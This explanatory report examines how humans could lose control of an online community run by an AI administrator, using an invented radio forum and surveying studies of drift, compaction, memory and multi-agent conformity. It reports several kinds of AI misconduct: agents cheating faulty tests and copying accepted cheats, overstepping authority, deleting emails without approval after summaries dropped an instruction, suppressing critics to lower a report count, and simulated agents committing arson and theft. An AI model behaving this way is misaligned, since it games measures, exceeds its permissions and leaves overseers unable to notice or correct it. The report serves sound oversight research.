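# Loss of human control when AI systems run an online community without intervention

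## What does it mean for AI to run an online community, and when is human control lost?

An online community is a group of people who meet regularly in a shared space on the internet, such as a discussion forum, a Facebook group or a subreddit (a topic board on the site Reddit). The owner, who set it up, usually runs it with a few moderators, who deal with spam, quarrels and rule-breaking and are often unpaid. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do nearly all of this work. An *AI administrator* is an AI system that holds the powers of a community's owner or moderators and uses them without approval for each action.

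AI systems already do some of the work of running online communities. In July 2026, the digital-rights group EFF described automated moderation as a permanent part of how platforms, including Meta's, govern speech. But Reddit still relies on volunteers, as Gilbert describes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). An AI agent administers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

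### The powers of an administrator

Running an online community takes roughly six powers. The first two are making rules and enforcing them, by removing posts and warning or suspending the people who wrote them. The third is ranking posts, by hand or with software, which determines what members see first. The others are admitting and expelling members, hearing appeals against decisions, and holding the servers, backups, domain name and passwords.

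In most communities, a few people hold nearly all of these powers at once. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can write public rules, moderate content and sanction users, according to *Governing online goods* (2022). Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein (2020), in *PolicyKit*, trace the pattern to the first online communities, which needed a technically skilled person to own and operate the server. That person could always shut the server down or throw people out, however democratic the community looked day to day. An AI that takes over as administrator therefore gets nearly absolute power just by filling the existing role.

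Zhang and colleagues distinguish everyday actions, such as posting a message, from actions that change how the community governs itself, such as rewriting a policy or appointing a moderator. An AI system that only enforces rules can misjudge a post, but one that can also amend the rules can change what counts as a misjudgement, so people can no longer tell from the current rules alone whether it is doing well.

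In an invented example, three founders set up a forum for people who repair old radios, and it now has 50,000 members. At the start they wrote a *charter*, the purpose and rules that humans set for a community and keep as the fixed standard for judging it later. The forum's purpose is to help members restore radios safely. Its charter forbids abuse, advertising and advice likely to electrocute someone, and it protects criticism of how the forum is run. An AI administrator makes 10,000 moderation decisions a day, using a second copy of the rules that it is allowed to amend.

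### Three degrees of delegation

One way to judge how much control the founders have handed over is to ask whether a decision would take effect if the human did nothing, a test from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). If it would not, the human is a "gate", which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. If it would, but the human can block or change it, the human is a "switch", or on the loop. In a third case, no human is involved.

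A gate and a switch are easy to confuse in practice because the screen may look much the same, with the same two buttons. Suppose an amendment to a forum rule is proposed while all three founders are on holiday. If the amendment needs a founder's signature (a gate), the old rule stands. If it takes effect after 48 hours unless a founder objects (a switch), the new rule passes.

Gates that require a person to check each decision take a lot of staff time. At 20 seconds per check, 10,000 decisions would take about 56 hours, or seven people working full days with no breaks. Checking only the doubtful cases can still leave a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI systems that work through long tasks, cites a test of two systems that had almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work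 and the other 39.2%. Those figures come from other kinds of task, but at similar rates the founders would face 3,000 to 4,000 reviews a day.

The degree of delegation is still a choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an AI agent's autonomy separately from its capability: a very capable system can still have to ask before each step. The choice can also differ from power to power. EFF, for instance, recommends that automated systems flag posts for review while human moderators decide the appeals. The founders of the radio forum settled on this arrangement:

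| Power | What the AI administrator does | What the founders do |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Amends the working rules | Receive a notice and can reverse the change (switch) |
| Enforcing rules | Removes posts, warns and suspends members | Nothing |
| Ranking posts | Orders the front page | Nothing |
| Admitting and expelling | Accepts newcomers, bans members | Nothing |
| Hearing appeals | Rules on every appeal | Can overturn a ruling (switch) |
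| Servers and passwords | Requests changes to the hosting | Must enter a password before anything happens (gate) |

Baum and Laux recognise that people can exercise control in advance by setting limits before a system acts, but only if people can also inspect how the system behaves and revise those limits. The fact that the founders wrote the charter is therefore not enough to keep humans in control. If nobody can revise the charter, writing it was ordinary design, which cannot correct what the system does afterwards.

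Baum and Laux add that overseers in the right position also need the capacity, information and authority to make that position effective. A founder who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it is still a gate in the causal sense, because nothing happens without the click, but provides very little check on the AI administrator.

### Drift and harmful states

*Drift* is a cumulative move of a community's rules, decisions or behaviour away from its charter, without any human having decided on it. Without a charter, drift can't be distinguished from the ordinary change that every community goes through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise treats drift as divergence from an explicit reference. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), a study of moderation in WhatsApp groups, notes that people typically make group rules by trial and error and often add new ones after something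 disruptive happens. If the founders decide that their forum should also cover televisions, that is not drift. It is drift if the AI administrator makes the same change through forty small amendments without anyone having chosen that direction, even if most members like the result.

That last case shows that drift can be harmless. A *harmful state* is a condition that damages members or outsiders and that the community's own processes tend to keep in place. Suppose the radio forum's working rules come to classify complaints about moderation as abuse. The AI administrator removes the complaints, rejects the appeals and expels the people who persist. Fewer complaints then appear, and the forum looks calm and friendly at a glance. Waiting will not fix the problem, because the same moderation that harms members also suppresses their complaints.

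### When an error becomes a loss of control

At 10,000 decisions a day, a 1% error rate produces 100 wrong decisions. Human control depends on whether people can still correct mistakes, so it would be odd to call each one a loss of control.

Suppose the AI administrator makes a single error by removing a sound post about testing a live circuit because it looks dangerous. The author writes to a founder, who restores the post. Now suppose the AI administrator amends the working rules to forbid all discussion of live circuits, and removes 150 posts a day for three weeks before a founder reads the notice. The result is 3,150 wrongful removals, all caused by the same mistaken rule. The founder then reverses the amendment and restores the posts from a backup, so people still have control even though the error persisted for weeks.

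In a worse version nobody reads the notice. The forum keeps backups for 90 days, and after four months a former member tracks down one of the founders. By then the oldest posts are gone for good and many of the people who wrote them have left. *Loss of control* is the point at which the responsible humans can no longer notice, stop or reverse what the AI administrator does in time to matter. A rough way to write the condition for keeping control is

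N + S + R < D

where N is the time people need to notice the problem, S the time to stop it, R the time to repair the damage, and D the time until the damage becomes permanent. With a weekly look at the log, N is at most seven days and the founders have weeks to spare. At four months, N alone exceeds D, and no skill in stopping or repairing can make up for it.

This condition does not depend on the number of errors. Thousands of wrongful removals may be recoverable, while a single deletion of an archive with no backup is not. D also depends on the kind of damage. A backup can restore posts, but it does not bring back a member who has moved to another radio community.

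### Published definitions, and how far a forum could fall

Most writing on loss of control is about much larger events than losing control of a forum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". A forum will rarely meet that standard in full, because the hosting company can switch off the server, and a court could order it to. But switching off the server would not give the founders their community back, which is what they want. The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* fits their situation better, because it depends on whether the human operator can still "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes.

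The definitions differ in which incidents they cover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the 2025 edition of the international report with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They discuss a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The European wording covers that incident, but the international report's does not, because people could easily regain control of the system afterwards.

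Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees instead. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict loss of control* means maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. They place an event on the scale by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national-level risks.

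On this scale, the radio forum cannot go beyond Deviation, because losses would have to average $28,000 for each of its 50,000 members to reach $1.4 billion. Bounded loss of control seems at least conceivable on a network with a billion users, where an average loss of $1.40 per user would be enough. No online community reaches the Strict degree by itself.

This placement probably understates what can go wrong in a small community. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario on their graph falls along the diagonal. They acknowledge that money is an imperfect proxy. The diagonal leaves out a forum in a harmful state, where the damage is small by national standards but may be irreversible for the people in it.

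### Losing control without an adversary

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human control, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control as they come to rely on AI for decisions. It concentrates on the active kind, and in February 2026 it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, such as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and blocking countermeasures. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a similar line between adversarial and accidental loss of control. His accidental cases include people who depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without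 it, and systems that interact too fast for anyone to oversee.

The passive route requires the AI to do much less. It does not have to evade oversight, because nobody is overseeing it, or acquire permissions, because the founders granted them on the first day.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems cannot work without people. A state depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and the officials who apply a law can use their judgement or refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens, and deliberate steering weakens with it. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each may correctly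 follow the goals it was given while the whole system moves away from what people want. Competition also weakens human control, because organisations that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not.

A forum's founders depend on human moderators to enforce its rules. Moderators who think a rule is stupid enforce it half-heartedly, argue about it among themselves, and sometimes quit. This is a nuisance for the founders, but it also limits the effect of bad rules. An AI administrator may apply the same rule thousands of times a day without any of this resistance, and the founders then lose a warning they may never have known they were getting.

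*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume unhindered technological progress, which is unlikely because technology develops inside a society that can slow or redirect it. This is a serious objection to a forecast about civilisation, but it has little force for the forum, because today's systems are enough there and the only people who could push back are three founders busy with other work.

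A better objection is that a forum, unlike a fully automated economy, still needs its members. They can leave, and an AI administrator that drives everyone away has no community left to run. This limits the harm, but perhaps only late, because leaving means giving up friends and years of shared work. A mass departure also ends the community without returning it to its charter.

Meanwhile, the founders lose different parts of their ability to step in at different times. They keep their authority longest, because their names stay on the hosting account. They lose information once they stop reading the notices, which is easiest to do when the forum seems to be running well. They lose capacity when the one founder who understood the server moves on and the other two have never restored a backup. Throughout, the founders still have the two switches and the gate listed in the table of powers.

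## How can an AI-run community drift into a harmful state?

Once its founders stop looking, a forum will end up far from its charter only if something keeps moving its rules or decisions in roughly the same direction. At least five mechanisms could do this without an attacker or a power-seeking AI system. Researchers have studied them mostly in *agents*, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

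### Improving the number instead of the forum

Suppose the founders ask the AI administrator to reduce the number of posts members report, currently 1,000 a week. Threads that criticise the moderation draw many reports because they turn into quarrels. The administrator starts closing these threads and suspending members who keep opening new ones. The charter protects such criticism, so each of these actions is a *wrongful removal*, meaning an action against a post or member that the charter would have allowed to stay.

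In this example, the critics are also the forum's most careful readers, 500 members who file 300 of the 1,000 weekly reports. If half of them give up and leave, reports fall by 15% while membership falls by only 0.5%. Advice that could electrocute someone is as common as before, but fewer people remain to report it. The drop in reports looks like an improvement, so the founders see no problem and the administrator continues as before.

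There is good evidence for the first step, in which an agent breaks a rule to satisfy a measure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test, and told agents who could not finish honestly to stop and explain why. With no word on how anyone would judge the work, 4 of 68 agents cheated. In a group that read one extra sentence, which stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 did. (The groups also differed in whether agents belonged to a team, though the team's record of past work was empty.)

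Agents also overstep their authority when a shortcut is useful but unnecessary. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting one outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already had the contact details it needed, but could search a manager's mailbox to write a better draft. The more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. This was rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded within bounds on 86% of the tasks. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of its tasks. Because the tasks were designed to tempt agents, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

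Neither study includes people who can leave. The second step, in which silenced members leave the forum and the measure improves as a result, is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with an AI administrator.

### Following its own precedents

A good moderator treats like cases alike, and some designers build this into their systems. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that turns each post into a structured description, finds the most similar cases in a library of past decisions, and combines their labels into a verdict. People can change the policy by editing the library, without retraining the underlying model. The system's verdicts are only as good as the library, and an AI administrator may well fill the library with its own verdicts.

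Suppose no founder hears about the live-circuit post that the administrator wrongly removed. The case goes into the library as "live circuit, dangerous, removed". The next such post resembles the stored case, so the administrator removes it and stores that decision too. After a month the library holds forty consistent decisions, all based on one mistake. A member who appeals now has to argue against what looks like settled practice.

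Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found much the same dependence in three agents. One answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any errors. The researchers then varied what each agent could add to its memory. In the strictest version, an agent could store only outputs that matched the known right answer, a check meant to simulate a careful human reviewer.

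| Success rate (%) | Adds nothing | Adds everything | Adds what a language model approves | Adds only what passes the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though only slightly worse in the network task. Screening by a language model gave mixed results, and the strict check gave the best results every time.

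An administrator may also write general rules for itself from past cases, and these can do more harm than the cases themselves. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that kept such self-written guidance with agents that discarded it after each task. Discarding it raised success rates in all four settings, with the largest gain from 26.7% to 54.7% and the smallest from 92.7% to 96.0%. They also describe how an error can persist after the rule that caused it is deleted. The agent acts on a faulty rule, a record of the action stays in memory, and the agent later infers the same rule from the record. For example, if a founder deletes "no posts about live circuits" from the working rules, the administrator could infer the rule again from hundreds of logged removals. The experiments found associations consistent with this loop but did not show that it occurs,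 and the paper does not claim that errors must grow.

The problem gets worse if the administrator also grades its own decisions. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, define the bias of a stored decision as the grade it received minus the grade it deserved. If wrong decisions get inflated grades, an agent that looks for highly graded cases may retrieve them more often, and even an agent that retrieves cases purely by similarity may give them more weight. For example, suppose a wrong decision would have a weight of 0.1 in the next decision if it had its proper grade of zero, but has a weight of 0.4 with its inflated grade. The mistake then has four times the influence, even if it is retrieved no more often.

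Adding a second AI grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Asadolahi and colleagues found that stronger models, and models from other developers, still tended to overrate the same wrong answers. If one AI system removes a forum's posts and a similar one hears the appeals, the second may therefore repeat the first's mistakes. Self-graded memory still improved accuracy on a test of database queries, from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%, and marking down the inflated grades raised it to 56.9%. An AI administrator that learns from its own decisions could thus improve on average while becoming more confident about particular mistakes.

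### How rules in words lose their force

The founders wrote their charter in ordinary sentences, and the administrator amends the working rules the same way. A safety rule written like this can stop governing what an AI system does, even though someone stated it at the start and nobody repealed it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this *constraint drift* in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They argue that a rule has force only if it is present when the agent acts, applies to the authority under which the agent acts, can be checked against the action's real effect, and leaves enough evidence for someone to reconstruct the decision afterwards.

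One paper lists five ways humans can lose control of an AI-run community. An agent's memory may omit or blur a rule. A delegated task may grow, so that permission to read becomes permission to edit. Information may leak through messages between agents. The log may record an action without the justification for it. And an agent may find that it succeeds more often by weakening a rule, much as the forum's administrator did with its reports.

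Memory is the best-studied of these. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, so software for long-running agents periodically replaces older history with a summary, a process called *compaction*. Suppose the radio forum's original instructions are "Remove abuse, but leave criticism of the moderation alone, however rude, unless it contains a threat." A summary shortens this to "Remove abuse and threats; tolerate some criticism of the moderation." The next summary reads "Remove abuse, threats and hostile posts about the moderation." Each edit seems reasonable, but the last version forbids much of the criticism that the first protected.

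After a reported incident in which an agent deleted a person's emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how agents handle a similar task (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Before the agent's history was compacted into a summary, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of such sessions to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. In a broader test, summaries kept an average of 17% of the side instructions that the researchers had inserted into long histories.

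Local rules seem to be the most fragile. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, in sessions where a later request invited the agent to break the rule. No model did so while the full rule was in context. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% overall. The rise was 50 percentage points for house rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but only 6 for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing private data. The protection for criticism of the moderators is a house rule, since a model would not learn from its general training that this forum tolerates rudeness towards its own administrator.

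Chen's results also show that this can be avoided. Two of the seven models hardly changed (0% and 4% violations). Violations also did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the software keeps out of compaction. Founders who put the charter there would protect it from compaction, but working rules kept in the administrator's notes or memory would still be at risk.

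Ordinary performance checks may miss the loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), models with very large context windows scored about the same on long tasks whether or not the software forced compaction. But in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An administrator could keep clearing its queue just as efficiently after losing the line about protected criticism.

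Rules can also weaken as they pass from one agent to the next. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which teams of agents handled private information. Forbidden details appeared in 27.2% of the final outputs but in 68.8% of the runs' internal messages. Filtering the final output cut the leaks there to 2.9% but did not reduce those in the internal messages. Similarly, a founder who read only the forum's published decisions would not see what the removal agents had passed to the appeals agent.

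The way a rule is applied can also change while its wording stays the same. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, whereas a language model judges by patterns in past language. If radio restorers start to joke about "murdering" a badly repaired set, the model may begin to apply the ban on abuse to those jokes. The paper supports this with argument rather than measurement, but better summaries would not fix the problem it describes.

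### Agents that copy one another

At 10,000 decisions a day, the AI administrator could be a team of agents, with some removing posts, others hearing appeals or admitting members, and all of them reading a shared log. Suppose one agent gets rid of an awkward complaint by classifying it as advertising, a decision the appeals agents seldom overturn, and the case is marked "closed" in the log. The next agent with an awkward complaint checks the log to see how others have handled them, and may do the same.

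Vaid's study, published in November 2026, mostly concerns this kind of imitation. Its 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, used the programming problems with the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's code from the previous round. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

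Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission, and that the cheat itself, whatever its label, shows them a way to pass the test when honest code does not. Both explanations could be right.

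To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%, but their timing mattered. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% did so after the same warning about a cheat that the record showed as accepted.

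Other results in the study suggest that cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem within the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had not), but the gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Moderation has no such test, and it is only a reasonable guess that "case closed" in a log would have the same effect as "accepted".

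Agents that adjust to one another can also develop a shared bias that none of them had before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each chose a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent had a record of only its last five games and was not told it belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a common name, and some names won far more often than expected by chance.

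When agents based on one model chose between two names, Q and M, they showed no detectable preference at the start, picking M 50.8% of the time. No test of a single new agent would therefore have revealed the bias that developed. By the third game, agents picked M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had failed to match twice responded differently depending on which letter it had tried first. More games then reinforced M's lead.

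In the follow-up paper *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that groups sometimes settled on the word their members individually disfavoured. Larger groups were also more predictable. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that ended on the favoured one rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. Agreeing on a name is very different from deciding whether a rude post is abuse. But if a team of moderating agents has to agree on a label for borderline criticism, it could settle on the harsher one even if each agent is even-handed when tested alone.

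Conformity may also explain why a group stays in a bad position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told one agent what all the others thought about a two-sided question and asked for its own opinion. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the answers fitted one formula well in almost every case:

P(m) = ½ · {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

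Here P is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion, and m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. With the illustrative values β = 2 and h = 0.1, the agent picks the first opinion about 60% of the time in an evenly divided group. In a group where 90% hold the second opinion (m = −0.8), it picks the first only about 6% of the time. A group of such agents therefore tends to keep its majority for the second opinion, even though each agent leans toward the first.

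In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50, shifted it to the opposite opinion and then left, and the group kept the new opinion. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change, because the models' own leaning was too strong. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it holds a position against its members' own leaning, whether or not that position is harmful. The result still matters for defining a harmful state, because it shows that a group of agents can keep a position after its cause is gone.

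### Defaults that loosen through ordinary conversation

The founders can change the administrator's behaviour without meaning to. Suppose one founder tells it on a busy Friday that it need not ask about obvious spam, and another complains about the number of notices and asks for "just the important ones this week". The administrator stores both remarks as standing preferences to act first in clear cases and send few notices. Months later, it amends a rule, classes the change as unimportant and sends no notice. The founders' power to reverse amendments depended on those notices, so they will now take much longer to discover a problem.

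Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, call this *unintended long-term state poisoning*. They tested it in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory, instructions and tool settings in text files and reads them again in later sessions. Their benchmark has 350 simulated conversations in English and Chinese. A fifth of them are routine exchanges of 24 turns with no attack in them, and the rest add one planted malicious instruction for comparison. After each conversation, the researchers graded what had changed in the files:

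harm score = sum over changed files of weight × (A + T + U) / 3

A, T and U each run from 0 to 3, with higher values meaning weaker authorisation (A), wider use of tools (T) and less supervised action (U). The weight is 3 for core files such as the main memory and 1 for the least influential files. A single change to the main memory graded 3 for A, 2 for T and 0 for U would score 5.

Routine conversations alone produced average scores between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model. The planted instructions produced scores between 3.7 and 7.1, so an attacker often added little to the score. Conversations that Xu and colleagues developed from 50 real chats scored lower, but still above zero for all four models. The score tends to overstate risk, since it flagged many changes that human judges thought minor, along with 87% of those they thought risky.

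However, it measures what the agent wrote down, not what it later did. The researchers also reset the files after every conversation, so they did not observe loosening that builds up over months, as in the forum example. How much such loosening would matter in the forum depends on the kind of limit. The password on the hosting account is a *hard constraint*, which the software enforces whatever the AI system decides, so friendly talk cannot weaken it. If the administrator decides which notices to send, the notices depend on *soft guidance*, an instruction in words that it may follow or ignore.

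### A model of errors that feed back

None of these studies observed a working community with human members. All five mechanisms have support only from tests of agents, and the support is uneven. Constraint drift comes nearest to everyday use, with the emptied inbox and the summaries of real coding sessions, although those involved one user and an assistant. Simulated societies such as Emergence World look more like communities, but their members are AI agents too. Nor has anyone measured how the mechanisms combine. A small model can at least show which quantity would matter most if they did. It is an illustration, with invented numbers:

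d(t+1) = g · d(t) + b

Here d is the wrongful-removal share, the percentage of the administrator's removals in a given week that the charter would not have allowed. New misjudgements add b = 0.5 percentage points of error each week. The factor g is the part of the past error that feeds back into the next week through precedents, self-written rules or agents that copy one another.

If g is below 1, old errors fade faster than they reproduce, and d approaches a ceiling. At the ceiling d no longer changes, so d = g·d + b, which gives d = b/(1 − g). With g = 0.9 that is 0.5/0.1, or 5 points. If g is above 1, each week's errors produce more than their own number and there is no ceiling. Starting from zero, the two cases develop as follows:

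| Week | d with g = 0.9 | d with g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 25.6 |

After a month, the share of removals that are wrongful differs between the two forums by about 0.4 percentage points. After half a year, that share has settled near 5% in one forum and is 25% in the other.

Outside correction can lower g by catching errors before they become precedents. To bring g from 1.05 down to 0.9, it has to catch one wrongful removal in seven, since 1.05 × 6/7 = 0.9. Nobody would need to check everything, but the checker has to catch real errors, and one that shares the administrator's blind spots may miss exactly those that recur. This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' comparison, in which screening by a language model helped the agents less than a check against the right answers did.

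If the correction starts in week 26, the 5-point ceiling applies again, but d takes another 29 weeks to come within a point of it. Reaching that level sooner would require reviewing the old decisions as well as checking the new ones.

The model treats g as constant and known, though nobody has estimated it for any community. It also doesn't show whether g must exceed 1 without outside correction, which is the subject of a separate mathematical argument about closed systems. With g = 1.05, the share would pass an impossible 100% in week 50, so growth has to slow at some point. The model's curve is smooth, but a summary that drops a rule causes a sudden jump. Conformity could give a team of agents two stable states, in which case lowering g a little might not return the team to its earlier state. The model also ignores violations that the administrator leaves alone, and it counts removing a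 joke the same as expelling a ten-year member.

It also doesn't account for people who leave. Once the forum's critics have gone, there is little criticism left to remove, so the wrongful-removal share could fall back below 5% without the administrator having corrected anything.

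## What did simulated societies of AI agents do when left to govern themselves?

In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town, put ten AI agents in each, and let them make their own laws for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes how the towns worked and how each ended up.

### Five towns with the same rules

Each agent was a language model with a name, a job, a long-term memory and more than 120 tools for actions such as walking to the library, sending a message, paying another agent or publishing a blog post. Each of the five towns had over 40 places, followed New York's time and weather, and gave the agents live news. The same ten characters lived in every town, and only the model behind them differed. One town ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Gemini 3 Flash, one on Grok 4.1 Fast and one on GPT-5-mini, while the fifth mixed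 all four.

Any agent could propose a law at the town hall. A law passed if at least 70% of all agents supported it, which meant seven agents in a full town, including the proposer. A separate AI system then carried out the decision, which could amend the constitution, redistribute credits, add a tool, or create or delete an agent. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's summary of the project, reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion.

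Agents also had to recharge to stay alive, because their energy fell constantly and they died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their recent work and winning their peers' votes.

The constitution initially had five articles, and the first allowed any part of the text to be amended, which made it more like the radio forum's working rules than its charter. The agents' instructions and tool descriptions, rather than the constitution, banned violence, theft and arson. The software didn't enforce these bans, so an agent could read that arson was a crime and still use the arson tool to set a building on fire.

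### How each town turned out

The crime totals below come from the company's summary. The rest comes from the paper, which scored the towns on eleven indicators that might also be useful for monitoring.

| Town | Crimes | Votes on proposals | Articles added | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 10 |
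| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Few proposals | 0 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | None | 0 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | More than in any other town | 15 | 3 |

The two sources differ on approval rates in the Grok and mixed towns. Emergence AI puts both between 55% and 85%, but Akkil and colleagues describe Grok's rate as high and the mixed town's as close to deadlock.

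The agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed only two crimes, but they all died. They filed some proposals and never voted on them. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) attributes their deaths to forgetting to prioritize their own survival. Counting rule violations alone would not have revealed that the town was failing.

Of the five towns, the Gemini town comes closest to a harmful state. Its agents committed about 46 crimes a day and were still committing them when the run ended. All ten were alive, voted regularly, and had the power to sanction or delete an offender. Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate between 55% and 85% as a sign of healthy debate, so by their measure these agents deliberated well. The debate didn't reduce the crime or stop the agents from building up elaborate shared stories that had no basis in the recorded state of the town.

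The Grok town had almost the same daily crime rate, with 183 crimes in about four days, but all of its agents died. Violence alone can't explain that difference. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the logs that Emergence AI released and concluded in *Guardrails Between Agents* that the agents had apparently died from lack of energy, not from crime, and that some still had credits they could have spent on recharging.

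In the mixed town, crime rose steeply for eleven days and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint of their own. Emergence AI mentions that crime may instead have levelled off because seven of the ten agents died. The radio forum's figures similarly improved because its critics left.

### Why Claude agents offended only in the mixed town

Two characters in the mixed town, Lovely and Kade, ran on Claude. Lovely committed no crimes, while Kade committed three, all against Flora, an agent running on Gemini that had been setting fire to buildings since day 4. By day 10 Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole its credits twice. In the all-Claude town, Kade had taken 1,826 actions without committing a crime.

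Emergence AI interprets this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its neighbours, which the paper calls *normative drift*. Retaliation fits the log better. If Kade had been copying its neighbours, it would likely have started fires or stolen from bystanders, and it did neither. Nobody burned anything down in the Claude town, so agents there had no occasion for revenge.

The numbers are also very small. Kade committed three offences in 4,122 actions. At that rate, a run of 1,826 actions would contain no offence about a quarter of the time by chance, and more often if offences come in bursts, as these did.

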